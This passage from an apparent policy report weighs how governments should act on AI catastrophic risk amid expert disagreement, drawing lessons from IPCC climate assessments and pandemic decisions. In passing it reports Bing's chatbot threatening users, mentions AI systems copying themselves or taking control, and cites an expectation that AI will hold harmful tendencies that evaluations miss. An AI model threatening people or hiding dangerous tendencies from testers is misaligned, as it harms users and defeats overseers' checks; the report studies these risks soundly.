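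People on opposite sides of the disagreement can support the less demanding measures. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Asterisk, 2025) with three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They disagree "wildly" about the long-term future, but they agree that developers should have to disclose their safety measures and that independent auditors should regularly examine AI systems during training. They also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and outside researchers, and more technical expertise in government.

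The two camps' estimates lead to different conclusions about spending on a national scale. Jones models a 1% risk of extinction a decade from now. He assumes that spending could remove up to half of this risk, and that a full year's economic output would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is then to spend 15.8% of output every year. If the risk is 0.5%, the figure falls to 8.3%, and his equations imply that below about 0.24% it is best to spend nothing. The skeptic's estimate is 0.12%, half of that threshold, and it covers the whole century. However, the model assumes a smooth relationship between spending and safety. If a few inexpensive measures could achieve much of the reduction, they would be worthwhile even if the total risk were far lower.

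People disagree most about how much harm would come from halting frontier training, the training of models more capable than any that exist. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts the people who would die while waiting for the medical advances that very powerful AI might bring. About 62 million people die each year, 0.8% of everyone alive. If AI would have saved them all, a one-year halt that removed a tenth of the extinction risk would be worthwhile only if the risk was above 7.8%. That threshold is between the camps' estimates. But many skeptics do not expect AI to abolish disease and aging soon after it arrives, so they think a halt would cause fewer deaths, as well as preventing less harm.

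Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, estimates that if an AI company gave all its computing power to safety research for 7.5 months and then resumed its original schedule, its customers would lose 4.1% of the value of its services over five years. If safety research is much less productive, they would lose 13%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 8% instead of the 75% Gan assumes at full speed. The 75% comes from the AI Futures Project, and a skeptic of that figure could accept the estimated losses but reject nearly all of the benefit. The model also leaves out how rivals would respond. Winter and Bullock doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the risk at all, because research would continue in authoritarian states.

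| Measure | Main costs | Likely threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Paperwork for a few companies | Below both estimates |
| Outside testing | Staff, and some delay to releases | Below both, if delays are short |
| Security | Unpriced, and rises with the attacker's skill | Below both for basic protection, perhaps between them for the strictest |
| Halt to frontier training | Lost services, slower medical progress, ground lost to rivals | Between the estimates, above both, or nonexistent if a halt would backfire |

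### What waiting can buy

When the experts disagree about a policy, the minister may want to wait until she knows more. Information is valuable to her only if it could change her decision. Suppose she gives the two experts equal weight and could find out, before deciding, which of them had read the evidence correctly. If the policy costs 0.1 or 25 units, the answer is worth nothing, because she would make the same choice either way. If it costs 1 unit, she would adopt it without the answer. There is a 50% chance she would learn that the skeptic is right and save 0.88 units by dropping the policy, so the answer is worth 0.44 units. If it costs 15 units, she would reject it without the answer. There is a 50% chance she would learn that the other expert is right and gain a net 5 units by adopting the policy, so the answer is worth 2.5 units.

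In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to avoid steps nobody can undo. Suppose a government could flood a valley to build a dam worth 60. The valley, if left wild, will prove to be worth either 100 or nothing, with equal chances, and scientists will know which in a year. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so the dam looks better today. But a government that waits can keep the valley if it proves valuable and build the dam if it doesn't, which is worth 80 on average. The gain of 20 is the option value of leaving the valley alone for now, and the government should wait unless waiting would lose more than that.

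Waiting preserves an option only under certain conditions. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a paper on how companies adopt AI, cites three from earlier research: a credible right to act later, a limit on the possible losses, and a meaningful decision still to make. A government that puts off AI rules may meet none of them. It might lack the staff or legal powers to act later, its losses could be unlimited, and there may be no meaningful decision left by then.

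Irreversible harm can also come from either developing AI quickly or slowing it down. Extinction is permanent, and nobody can recall an AI model after its developer has published the weights. But people who die waiting for a cure cannot benefit when it comes, and a country that loses its lead may never regain it. Regulations are also hard to change once governments have adopted them. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes a similar conflict between two ways of learning about a technology. People can learn by using it more widely, which might irreversibly spread something dangerous, or by letting time pass, which delays the benefits. The paper proposes a cap on how fast use may grow, which regulators adjust as they learn, and proves that this gives the best worst-case outcome.

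How long to wait depends on how quickly safety research advances in the meantime. In Bostrom's models, the longest delays make sense when it advances slowly but steadily. If it advances quickly, a short delay is enough, and if it hardly advances, a delay usually achieves little.

The minister also needs the evidence to arrive before she has to decide. One of the best cruxes due to resolve by 2030 would close only about 5% of the gap between the camps. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared its questions with an oracle that could reveal whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe. For at least half the participants in each camp, at least one question was at least 5–10% as informative as the oracle.

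New evidence can settle a decision even if the camps still disagree about the risk, because it only has to move one of them across the threshold. If the threshold is 1%, the skeptic would cross it after seeing a result about eight times as likely if a catastrophe was coming as if it wasn't. The concerned expert would drop below 1% only after seeing a result about 25 times as likely if no catastrophe was coming as if one was. Weaker evidence could therefore unite the camps in favor of this policy than against it.

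Such evidence may still come late. The Institute for Progress says AI progress could accelerate with little warning once AI does most AI research, and cites a forecast by METR that AI will automate over 99% of that research by 2032. Winter and Bullock say a government needs years to recruit experts, arrange secure testing and write workable legal powers. A minister who waited for the answers due in 2030 might not start building an agency until she already needed one.

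### How much evidence policy should require

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) criticizes a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors, who wrote that governments should have strong evidence of a risk before they adopt highly committal policies. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, also appealed to empirical evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models.

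Casper and colleagues reply that a high standard can stop governments from obtaining the evidence they need. Companies choose what to reveal. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on the cause. Researchers also study the harms that are easiest to measure, and they cannot collect examples of a disaster that has never happened. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research as a way to delay regulation. Casper and colleagues also object that five of the 17 authors had business ties the article did not disclose, though a note was later added saying that some affiliations were missing.

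They distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do, from process rules, which govern how developers do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that a lack of evidence can justify postponing substantive rules. But a lack of evidence is a reason to introduce process rules sooner, because those rules produce evidence. They list 15 goals, including registering advanced models with the government, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures and incident reports. They answer the objection that such rules lead to heavier regulation by saying that this would happen only if policymakers concluded from the information that it was necessary. That is a good answer if policymakers interpret the information correctly.

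The two groups disagree less than this exchange suggests. Bommasani and colleagues also called for a model registry, testing and incident reporting, although Casper and colleagues complain that Bommasani's group gave regulators no particular role. Supporters of evidence-based policy have since urged governments to encourage testing before release, require more disclosure and protect outside researchers from legal action. Both groups can accept the principle behind the threshold, that a more burdensome policy needs stronger evidence. They could still disagree about moderately burdensome measures, such as giving testers the power to block a release. Tokson disagrees more with the evidence-based group than Casper and colleagues do, because he prefers meaningful regulation now even to a flexible wait-and-see policy.

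### Commitments that depend on a test

A government can also decide now what it will do if a test shows that AI has a given capability. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help develop ways of pacing AI development. The Institute for Progress interprets pacing as a conditional rule. Experts would specify the kinds of automated AI research likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If a company crossed a threshold, the government would encourage it to move people and computing power to safety research or serving customers.

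Conditional rules are useful when experts are divided, because people who disagree about whether AI will reach some level of capability can agree on what to do if it does. In an earlier example, a concerned forecaster's estimate would rise from 20% to 26% if testers found dangerous capabilities. A policy that costs 25 units is not worthwhile for her today, but it would be after such a finding. Suppose the same finding would raise the skeptic's estimate from 0.12% to 1%. He would still reject that policy, but the highest cost he would accept for one that removed a tenth of the risk would rise from 0.12 units to 1. He also sees only a 10% chance of the finding, so he expects to give up little by agreeing in advance.

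AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* includes a proposal with a similar attraction. As Gan describes it, outside assessors would estimate the existential risk each company creates, and no company could exceed a limit of, for example, 1% a month. Someone who puts the risk at 0.12% for the entire century would expect the limit never to apply. But the assessors would have to come from the same divided field, so the result could depend on which camp they belonged to. Experts can agree more easily on whether an AI system can copy itself to another computer than on the probability that it will end civilization.

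The trigger may also come too late. In Gan's scenario, the most advanced model would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows unless safety research improved. Researchers would have to halve the danger almost six times. Even with all the lab's computing power, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, so a trigger that fired a year before the model was ready would not leave enough time. Lawmaking adds to the delay. The Institute for Progress cites data showing that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. If a response took two years to organize, AI could by then complete tasks more than ten times as long. Tests can also miss a danger entirely. The joint essay in Asterisk states a shared expectation that AI systems will have harmful tendencies that evaluations often fail to detect.

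A government could set the trigger earlier, at a warning sign instead of the dangerous capability itself, but this would cause more false alarms, which skeptics would resent paying for. Preparing the response in advance is cheaper. Winter and Bullock think governments should spend "almost unlimited" money on preparation, because even a 5% chance that a measure helps would be worth many times its cost. That goes too far, since the same money could reduce other risks, but this objection doesn't matter for an agency that costs only $84 million a year.

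### When the disagreement is about values

The calculations so far set the loss from a catastrophe at 1,000 units. People disagree about that figure too, and no forecast can show who is right. Suppose one official counts only people alive today, while another also counts future generations and puts the loss a thousand times higher. For the policy that costs 25 units, the first official's threshold is 25% and the second's is 0.025%. The first should reject the policy and the second should adopt it, whichever camp they believe.

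Nick Bostrom has reached very different conclusions by starting from different values. In his 2026 paper, he considers only people who already exist and assumes they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence and about 1,400 if it goes well. Launching it immediately would then lengthen their lives on average unless the chance that it killed everyone was above 97%, because 3% of 1,400 is about 40. If superintelligence would add only 20 years, the limit would fall to 33%.

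In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom counts everyone who might ever live and concludes that standard utilitarians should care more about the safety of technological development than its speed. If humanity could last a billion years, one more percentage point of extinction risk would lose as much of its future, in expectation, as ten million years of delay.

In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a defender of the paper says that concern for existing people may be only one part of a sound moral view. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

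Some measures are worthwhile on either set of values. Jones gives future generations no weight and still finds that spending at least 1% of economic output a year to reduce the risk is justified in most of the cases he considers. For a halt to AI development, the choice of values could decide the answer. AI experts have no special authority on how much people not yet born should count. If the minister asks them only whether she should support a halt, she cannot separate their forecasts from their value judgments. She should ask them separately how likely a catastrophe is, how much a halt would reduce the risk, and what would be lost by halting.

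## How climate policy handled divided experts

Since 1990 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has divided the argument over climate change into questions that experts can answer separately. Experts have come to agree on some of these questions. In its 2021 *Summary for Policymakers*, the IPCC called it "unequivocal" that human influence has warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land.

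Climate experts stayed divided on some questions for decades. One is climate sensitivity, the warming that would eventually result from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. An American panel put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C in 1979. The IPCC gave the same range in 2013 and offered no best estimate because different kinds of evidence pointed to different values. It narrowed the likely range to 2.5–4°C in 2021. Estimates of the economic damage from warming vary so widely that the IPCC declined to give a range for the world as a whole in its 2022 report on impacts. Experts also disagree about how quickly the ice sheet of West Antarctica could collapse.

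Governments adopted climate treaties in 1992, 1997 and 2015 while experts still disagreed about climate sensitivity, the amount of warming that a doubling of carbon dioxide would eventually cause. Every estimate in the range implied that more emissions would bring more warming, so governments could agree to limit emissions while they argued about how much to limit them. AI experts agree on less, since some of them think that restricting AI would make a catastrophe more likely.

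### How the IPCC reports confidence

The IPCC's authors judge each finding by the strength of the evidence and by how far experts agree. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, told them to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust and agreement as low, medium or high. These ratings guide their choice of a confidence level, from "very low" to "very high." If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only those ratings, without a confidence level. Under this rule, a minister who asked about existential catastrophe from AI would probably learn only that the evidence is limited and agreement is low.

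Confidence is different from probability, for which the authors use separate terms, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%. Someone can have very high confidence that a lottery ticket has a low chance of winning. Under the guidance, authors also shouldn't use "about as likely as not," which means 33% to 66%, for something they know nothing about.

Under this system, agreement raises confidence, which makes sense only if the experts formed their views somewhat independently. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that authors write down their own assessments before discussion begins, much as Lewis would have each expert report how the evidence looked before hearing from the others.

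Governments then approve the summary line by line. Their delegates can object to any sentence, and the scientists who wrote the underlying chapters check each change against them. This process makes it hard for a government to disown a finding later, but it also lets governments keep unwelcome material out of the summary. In 2014 delegates removed figures that grouped countries' emissions by income, although the figures stayed in the full report. Governments also negotiate the reports' outlines and deadlines. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–28 February 2025* (2025) describes a meeting that ended more than 30 hours late without agreement on when the next reports would be due.

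### The ice sheet that did not fit in the range

Most of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on ground below sea level, and floating ice shelves hold it back. In 1978 the glaciologist John Mercer warned that warming could destroy those shelves, and that nobody could tell whether the models were too optimistic or too pessimistic. Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2023), in *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users*, trace what the IPCC's authors made of the danger:

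| Report | Rapid ice loss before 2100 |
|---|---|
| 1990 | "Unlikely" |
| 1995 | Likelihood "low" |
| 2001 | "Very unlikely," as experts "widely agreed" |
| 2007 | Likelihood impossible to assess |
| 2013 | Could add several tenths of a meter to sea level |
| 2021 | Could add more than a meter if emissions are high |

The 2001 agreement lasted about six years, until researchers observed changes in the ice that their models could not explain. Experts who agree that something is very unlikely may all be relying on models that leave it out, and skeptics about AI risk could be making the same mistake.

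The IPCC (2007) projected that the sea would rise by 0.18 to 0.59 meters by the 2090s, depending on emissions. It calculated that faster ice flow might add 0.1 to 0.2 meters to the upper end, but left this out of the range because understanding was "too limited" to judge how likely it was. The table in the summary mentioned the omission only in a column heading, and RealClimate (2007), a blog by climate scientists, corrected news reports that the IPCC had lowered its projection. Scienceline's *The Iceflow Cometh* (2007) reported that many scientists thought the IPCC had underestimated the threat to coastal cities.

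Some researchers called it courageous to refuse to give a number that the science could not support, while others expected the refusal to cause confusion. Experience with the next IPCC report, in 2013, gives some support to the second group. That report described the possible collapse in a written caveat beside its main range. Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used the 2013 figures without help from an IPCC author. Four considered greater ice loss, but only one cited the caveat as the reason. Four also put the chance of sea level staying within the "likely" range at 90%, when the IPCC had meant about 66%.

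### Testing the experts before counting them

In *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment*, Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2019) tried to quantify what the models left out. In 2018 they questioned 22 ice-sheet experts at two workshops. Each expert first answered 16 test questions whose answers the organizers could check. For example, a question from an earlier exercise asked how much ice Iceland's main glaciers had gained or lost in 2009–2010. For each question, the experts gave a middle estimate and a range that they thought had a 90% chance of containing the true answer. If an expert judges their own uncertainty well, about 14 of their 16 ranges should contain the true answer. Narrower ranges also earned more weight, because a very wide range is likely to contain the true answer but isn't very informative.

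The test eliminated most of the experts. In the study's supplement, Bamber and colleagues explain that they set aside the answers of two people who had misunderstood the task. Of the other 20, only eight passed, and two of those eight received 58% of the total weight. The researchers then took a weighted plain average of the experts' probability distributions:

| Warming by 2100 | Ice sheets, median | Ice sheets, 5% chance of exceeding | Total rise, median | Total rise, 5% chance of exceeding |
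|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.26 m | 0.81 m | 0.69 m | 1.26 m |
| 5°C | 0.51 m | 1.78 m | 1.11 m | 2.38 m |

After adjusting for differences in temperature, they put the top of their "likely" range for the ice sheets' contribution to sea-level rise at 94 centimeters, almost three times the 35 centimeters in the 2013 report.

Differences in weight among the eight experts who passed hardly mattered, since equal weights gave nearly the same range for 2100. Leaving out the other 12 had a larger effect. In a simpler calculation that treated the ice sheets as independent, the median for 5°C of warming was 81 centimeters when all 20 experts were weighted equally and 51 when they were weighted by performance. At least by the standard of the test, the most alarmed experts in this group were not the best judges.

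That standard may not be the right one. The researchers could check their method only against questions with known answers, and an expert who is realistic about last decade's glaciers may still misjudge a collapse that nobody has seen. An organizer could test AI experts in a similar way, on benchmark scores or chip prices. But accuracy in the 2022 forecasting tournament was almost unrelated to views on existential risk, so weighting experts by their test results might do little to settle the disagreement.

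The experts' uncertainty had also grown since a similar exercise in 2012, even though research had advanced. Bamber and colleagues say this is not unusual, because learning more about a complicated system can reveal more ways for it to go wrong. Waiting for more research therefore doesn't guarantee a narrower range.

### How the 2021 report used the disagreement

The 2021 report kept the disputed forecasts separate from the rest. Its main projections included only processes understood with at least medium confidence, and put sea-level rise by 2100 at 0.28 to 1.01 meters, depending on emissions (Antarctic Environments Portal repeats these figures). Its low-confidence projections also drew on Bamber's experts and on a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse under their own weight. As RealClimate quotes the summary, a rise approaching 2 meters by 2100 and 5 meters by 2150 "cannot be ruled out"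 if emissions are very high.

The sea-level assessment reported the outer limits of all the competing forecasts instead of averaging them, which resembles Elkin's proposal to keep every expert's probability. For the year 2300, with very high emissions, the ice-cliff model gave 9.5 to 16.2 meters of sea-level rise and the other methods gave 1.7 to 6.3. Averaging the midpoints would give about 8.4 meters, which is outside both ranges.

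A wide range can still be useful if planners know which part of it to use. The IPCC suggested in 2019 that planners might rely on the likely range for investments that are easy to adapt, but should also consider higher figures for critical infrastructure. California's guidance similarly recommends an extreme scenario for projects that can tolerate very little risk and a lower figure for the rest. Planners in both groups accept the same science but need different amounts of protection.

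Kopp and several of his co-authors worked on the IPCC's reports, so their favorable account of the 2021 format is not independent. They accept that nobody yet knows whether the format leads to better coastal planning.

The 2021 report labels the extreme case "low-likelihood, high-impact," a term the IPCC defines as covering outcomes whose probability is "low or not well known." According to the IPCC's *Progress Reports* (2026), scientists at a November 2025 workshop recommended dropping "low-likelihood" because it suggests that the IPCC has assessed the likelihood and found it to be low. They proposed "high impact potential" for events whose probability is not well known. The IPCC co-sponsored the workshop but has not endorsed its recommendations.

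The IPCC's next report on climate science will be the first with a chapter devoted to abrupt changes and tipping points, the thresholds beyond which part of the climate system reorganizes. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Delays and Disagreements* records that governments had earlier put off a decision on an expert meeting about the subject. The IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft for August 10 to October 2, 2026, so the authors still have time to change the label.

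### When disagreement lowers the discount rate

Economists disagree about how much people should pay now to prevent damage in the distant future. Much depends on the discount rate, the percentage by which a future benefit loses value for each year of delay. In the best-known dispute, Nicholas Stern favored a rate of about 1.4% and William Nordhaus about 4.5%. In *Gamma Discounting*, Weitzman (2001) surveyed 2,160 economists and found that their disagreement makes the appropriate rate fall over time, even if each of them believes in a constant rate.

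Suppose Stern and Nordhaus each have a 50% chance of being right, and a government wants to know what it should pay today to prevent $1 billion of damage in the future:

| Years until the damage | Value at 1.4% | Value at 4.5% | Average value | Single rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $870 million | $644 million | $757 million | 2.8% |
| 100 | $249 million | $12 million | $131 million | 2.1% |
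| 300 | $15 million | $1,800 | $8 million | 1.6% |

At a discount rate of 4.5%, damage in the distant future is worth almost nothing today, so that valuation adds almost nothing to the average. The effective rate therefore moves toward the lower of the two rates.

If the government averaged the two economists' rates instead of their values, it would use a rate of 2.95%, and the damage in 100 years would be worth about $55 million, less than half of $131 million. The $55 million is almost exactly the geometric mean of the two values, so the choice resembles the one between a plain average and a geometric mean of the AI experts' estimates. In both cases, the plain average gives more influence to whoever thinks more is at stake.

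Britain and France have adopted declining discount rates, as Freeman, Groom and Pizer note. But Weitzman's argument assumes that any of the economists could turn out to be right. If they were all making independent estimates of the same future interest rate, the average of 2,160 answers would leave little doubt about that rate, so the discount rate would hardly decline. If they disagree about what people owe their descendants, no discovery will show who was right, and it's unclear what a 50% chance of being right would mean.

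Experts may also disagree less than Weitzman's survey suggested, because people who prefer different discount rates can sometimes accept the same one. His respondents gave rates from −3% to 27%, but when Drupp and colleagues (2018) surveyed more than 200 experts for *Discounting disentangled*, over three-quarters found 2% acceptable. A minister could likewise ask AI experts which policies they could accept as well as which they prefer.

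### Consensus that hides extremes, and disputes that are not real

The historian Naomi Oreskes, the climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer and the philosopher Dale Jamieson argued in 2019 that the search for consensus leads scientists to understate danger. In their example, most scientists put some quantity between 1 and 10, while a few think it could reach 100. Everyone can agree on 1 to 10, so the group reports that range and leaves out the higher figure. If the two AI experts had to sign a joint statement, they could agree that the risk is at least 0.12%, the skeptic's estimate. In an earlier paper with two colleagues, Oreskes and Oppenheimer suggested that scientists' habits of restraint also push them toward less dramatic predictions.

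This criticism applies well to the 2007 sea-level range, but extreme estimates can also be too high. After the 2021 report, the US government lowered its highest planning scenario for 2100 from 2.5 to 2.0 meters. Van de Wal (2022) put the high-end rise by 2100 at up to 1.6 meters. A panel should therefore report the extreme estimates and the reasons for them, without assuming that the true value is near the top of the range.

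The public saw more disagreement among scientists about human-caused warming than there was. In *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), Oreskes and Erik Conway showed that some of the scientists who questioned it had earlier helped the tobacco industry cast doubt on the dangers of smoking. In 1998 a group convened by the American Petroleum Institute drafted a plan that defined victory as getting ordinary citizens to recognize uncertainties in climate science. Journalists who wanted to be fair made this easier. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff studied leading American newspapers from 1988 to 2002 and found that about half of the articles gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of warming. A minister who relied on those articles would have thought the experts were evenly split.

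She can guard against this by checking what researchers say in surveys and publications, and who pays the people who dispute them. The disagreement about AI passes that test, because it appears in large surveys of researchers and persisted after the 2023 adversarial collaboration. A company could still exploit it by publicizing only the side that suits its business. The history of climate denial is a poor reason to dismiss skeptics about AI, because most of them are not contradicting an established finding.

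### Where the comparison with AI holds

The dispute about AI risk is more like the dispute about ice sheets than the one about human-caused warming. Nobody has watched an ice sheet collapse under present conditions or an AI system take control from humanity, and in both fields experts have to use judgment where theory is incomplete. Assessments of AI risk could use the IPCC's methods for such cases, which are to rate evidence and agreement separately, question experts one at a time, and show disputed forecasts next to accepted ones.

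But glaciologists have much more evidence than AI researchers do. Satellites measure how much ice is melting, and the sea is now rising by about 4.7 millimeters a year, more than twice as fast as in the early twentieth century. Researchers can also study how ice sheets shrank in earlier warm periods, and they have tested much of the underlying physics. AI researchers can measure how quickly systems improve, but they have no tested theory of how AI could cause extinction and no past cases to study. Calibrated weights or carefully worded confidence levels cannot make up for this lack of evidence.

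Coastal planners also have more time. The IPCC's warning about ice sheets took 14 years to move from a column heading in the 2007 summary to a curve on the main sea-level graph in the 2021 summary. Meanwhile, the sea rose slowly enough for cities to revise their plans, and engineers can raise a sea wall in stages. If the concerned camp is right about AI, an AI body modeled on the IPCC that took as long could deliver its assessment after the decisions it was meant to inform.

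## How pandemic policy handled divided experts

Health officials facing a new virus may have only days or weeks to decide, whereas coastal planners can revise a sea wall over decades. In 1976 American officials decided that the possibility of a pandemic alone justified vaccinating the whole country. In 2020 the World Health Organization (WHO) waited for stronger evidence before telling people that COVID-19 spreads through the air. British ministers that year relied on written statements of what their scientists agreed on.

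### The swine flu vaccine of 1976

In February 1976 a new influenza virus killed a soldier at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, and tests suggested it had infected hundreds of other recruits. It was related to the virus that caused the 1918 pandemic, which killed about half a million Americans, and few people under 50 were likely to be immune. Investigators found no sign that it was spreading between people anywhere else.

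*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) draws on interviews to reconstruct the meeting of March 10, 1976, at which the government's vaccine advisers agreed that a pandemic was possible. Most of them privately put the chance between 2% and 20%, and the virologist Edwin Kilbourne thought a pandemic very likely, but they never compared their figures. They also didn't separate the chance that the virus would spread from the chance that it would be severe. An adviser who gave 2% to each would put the chance of a pandemic as severe as 1918's at 0.04%, while one who gave 20% to each would put it at 4%, a hundred times higher.

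These differences disappeared as the advice moved up through the government. David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control, wrote a memo describing a "strong possibility" of widespread swine flu. When the health secretary, David Mathews, asked how probable it was, an official answered, "Unknown." Mathews took this to mean more than zero. He thought that was enough, because no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a 2% or 5% chance had seemed too small to act on. The same day, he told the budget director that the virus was projected to kill a million Americans.

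President Gerald Ford then called a meeting of scientists and asked for a show of hands on whether to proceed. Every hand went up. He asked for objections, heard none, and offered to see any doubters privately. One scientist later regretted keeping quiet. Russell Alexander, the adviser who had argued most clearly for a pause, had not been invited. Ford announced the same afternoon that the government would buy enough vaccine for "every man, woman, and child in the United States."

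One of the advisers, Reuel Stallones, explained the reasoning with four cases. A pandemic might come or not, and the government might vaccinate people or not. Public health would suffer avoidable harm only if a pandemic came and the government had not vaccinated. This argument would be sound if the vaccine were harmless, but it caused roughly one extra case of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, for every 100,000 people who received it. No pandemic came, and officials suspended the program in December after linking the vaccine to the syndrome. By then, more than 40 million people had been vaccinated.

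That outcome doesn't show Ford was wrong to prepare. Even a 2% chance of a pandemic that would kill 100,000 people means 2,000 expected deaths. In *Reflections*, their chapter on the affair's lessons, Neustadt and Fineberg criticize Sencer for combining two decisions with different deadlines. Manufacturers, who grew the vaccine in eggs, needed an order within two weeks, but the government could have postponed the injections until an agreed trigger, such as a second outbreak of a given size.

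Sencer's staff had considered stockpiling the vaccine but rejected the idea because air travelers could carry the virus across the country within days, while the vaccine takes two weeks to work. Skeptics in the states later claimed they could have planned and completed vaccinations within two months of a second outbreak. Two months might have been too slow, so stockpiling was also a gamble, but the advisers never weighed it against the risks of injecting 200 million people.

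Alexander had asked at the March meeting what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile, but nobody answered. Neustadt and Fineberg recommend that officials ask their experts for probabilities and, if the experts refuse, ask Alexander's question instead. Probabilities would have given Ford a way to reconsider, whereas a summer without outbreaks could not refute the claim that a pandemic was "possible." Suppose a coming pandemic had an 80% chance of causing another outbreak somewhere by October. When none appeared, an adviser who had put the chance of a pandemic at 20% should have lowered it to about 5%, and one who had put it at 2% should have lowered it to about 0.4%. Ford could have updated the whole range from 2% to 20% in this way, without a single agreed number.

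### Airborne spread and masks

In March 2020 the WHO announced on social media that COVID-19 was "NOT airborne." It said the virus spread mainly through contaminated surfaces and droplets that soon fall to the ground, and it recommended keeping a distance and washing hands. Researchers who study aerosols, particles small enough to float in the air, thought people were also inhaling the virus from across rooms. If they were right, keeping a meter or two apart indoors was not enough, and people also needed better ventilation.

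In July 2020, 239 scientists backed an appeal by Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton for health authorities to recognize airborne spread. They conceded that not everyone accepted that the virus spread this way, but argued that the evidence was strong enough for the precautionary principle to apply. Within days the WHO replied that it could not rule out airborne spread in crowded, poorly ventilated rooms. It listed inhaled aerosols as a route of infection in its public guidance in spring 2021, and began to call the virus "airborne" that December, 21 months after saying it was not.

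Infection-control specialists and aerosol scientists applied different standards of evidence to whether COVID-19 was airborne. The infection-control specialists wanted direct proof and pointed out that COVID-19 seemed less contagious than measles, a disease they agreed was airborne. The aerosol scientists reasoned from physics and from outbreaks in which one person had infected others across a room. The WHO treated "not airborne" as the default until it was disproved, although the evidence for it was also weak. Governments could have advised people to open windows without deciding who was right.

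The case for masks depended even less on the dispute, because a mask catches some large droplets as well as some aerosols. Yet in April 2020 the WHO still said that the evidence did not support mask-wearing by healthy people in public, and it changed this advice only in June. A measure with few drawbacks can be worthwhile even if it probably won't help much. Hospitals were short of masks that spring, but people could make cloth ones at home. Later trials gave mixed results. In the largest, Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in villages in Bangladesh and found about a tenth fewer symptomatic infections than in other villages, although fewer than half of the people wore them. This modest benefit would have been worth having early in an epidemic, when each infection leads to many others.

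### Whether to follow the experts who warn

In a book on the pandemic written in April 2020, the philosophers Nikil Mukerji and Adriano Mannino used the example of masks to argue that a government should sometimes follow a minority of experts. Kraft (2020) sets out and criticizes their argument in *Nikil Mukerji, Adriano Mannino*. In late March, several leading German experts opposed advising the public to wear masks, while a few, including the virologist Alexander Kekulé, were in favor. Wrongly rejecting masks might let the virus spread out of control and kill many people, whereas wrongly recommending them would cause only a minor nuisance. Mukerji and Mannino concluded that when one mistake would be so much worse than the other, the government should follow the minority that warns of the worse outcome.

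Kraft objects that they never make clear whether this is advice about what to believe or what to do. Some passages concern gaining knowledge from experts, and others concern which measures to take. The difference matters because the harm from a mistake is a reason to wear a mask but is not evidence that masks work. Kraft adds that a government that adopted masks against most experts' advice would be making its own judgment about risk, and should not present the policy as the experts' advice. If hospitals then ran out of masks, the politicians would be responsible.

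Despite this objection, most of the argument still works as a rule for action. A minister could have thought that masks were probably useless and still recommended them. But Kraft raises the more serious problem that experts also disagreed about the harm a mask policy might do. One member of the majority, Jonas Schmidt-Chanasit, later said that recommending masks in March would have caused chaos. If the government also has to guard against that possibility, following the rule means taking the majority's advice. AI policy has the same problem, since some experts warn that restrictions would backfire.

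Hindsight also makes minorities of experts who warn of danger look more reliable than they are. People remember Kekulé because most governments eventually adopted masks, but Kilbourne was also in such a minority, and the pandemic he warned of never came. Kraft points out that an isolated group's suspicion that coffee causes cancer is not enough to justify giving up coffee. The experts who favored masks had a better case because many of their colleagues in East Asia agreed with them. A minister therefore needs some evidence that a warning is plausible, as well as a reason to think that ignoring it would do serious harm.

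### Two declarations in October 2020

On October 4, 2020, the epidemiologists Jay Bhattacharya, Sunetra Gupta and Martin Kulldorff published the Great Barrington Declaration, which urged governments to protect people at high risk and let everyone at low risk live normally and build up immunity through infection. Ten days later, 80 researchers replied in *The Lancet* with the John Snow Memorandum, which called this strategy "a dangerous fallacy unsupported by scientific evidence." Thousands of scientists and doctors signed each statement, but their signatures didn't show which of the statement's claims each person accepted.

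| Question | Great Barrington Declaration | John Snow Memorandum | What kind of question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a country protect vulnerable people while the virus spreads among everyone else? | Yes, with targeted measures | No, and up to 30% of people may be vulnerable | Forecast |
| Will infection lead to lasting immunity in the population? | Yes | No evidence that it will | Forecast |
| Is it worth keeping restrictions until vaccines arrive? | No, the damage would be irreparable | Yes, vaccines should arrive within months | Forecast and values |
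| Which burdens are unfair? | Keeping children out of school | Isolating a large part of the population for a long time | Values |

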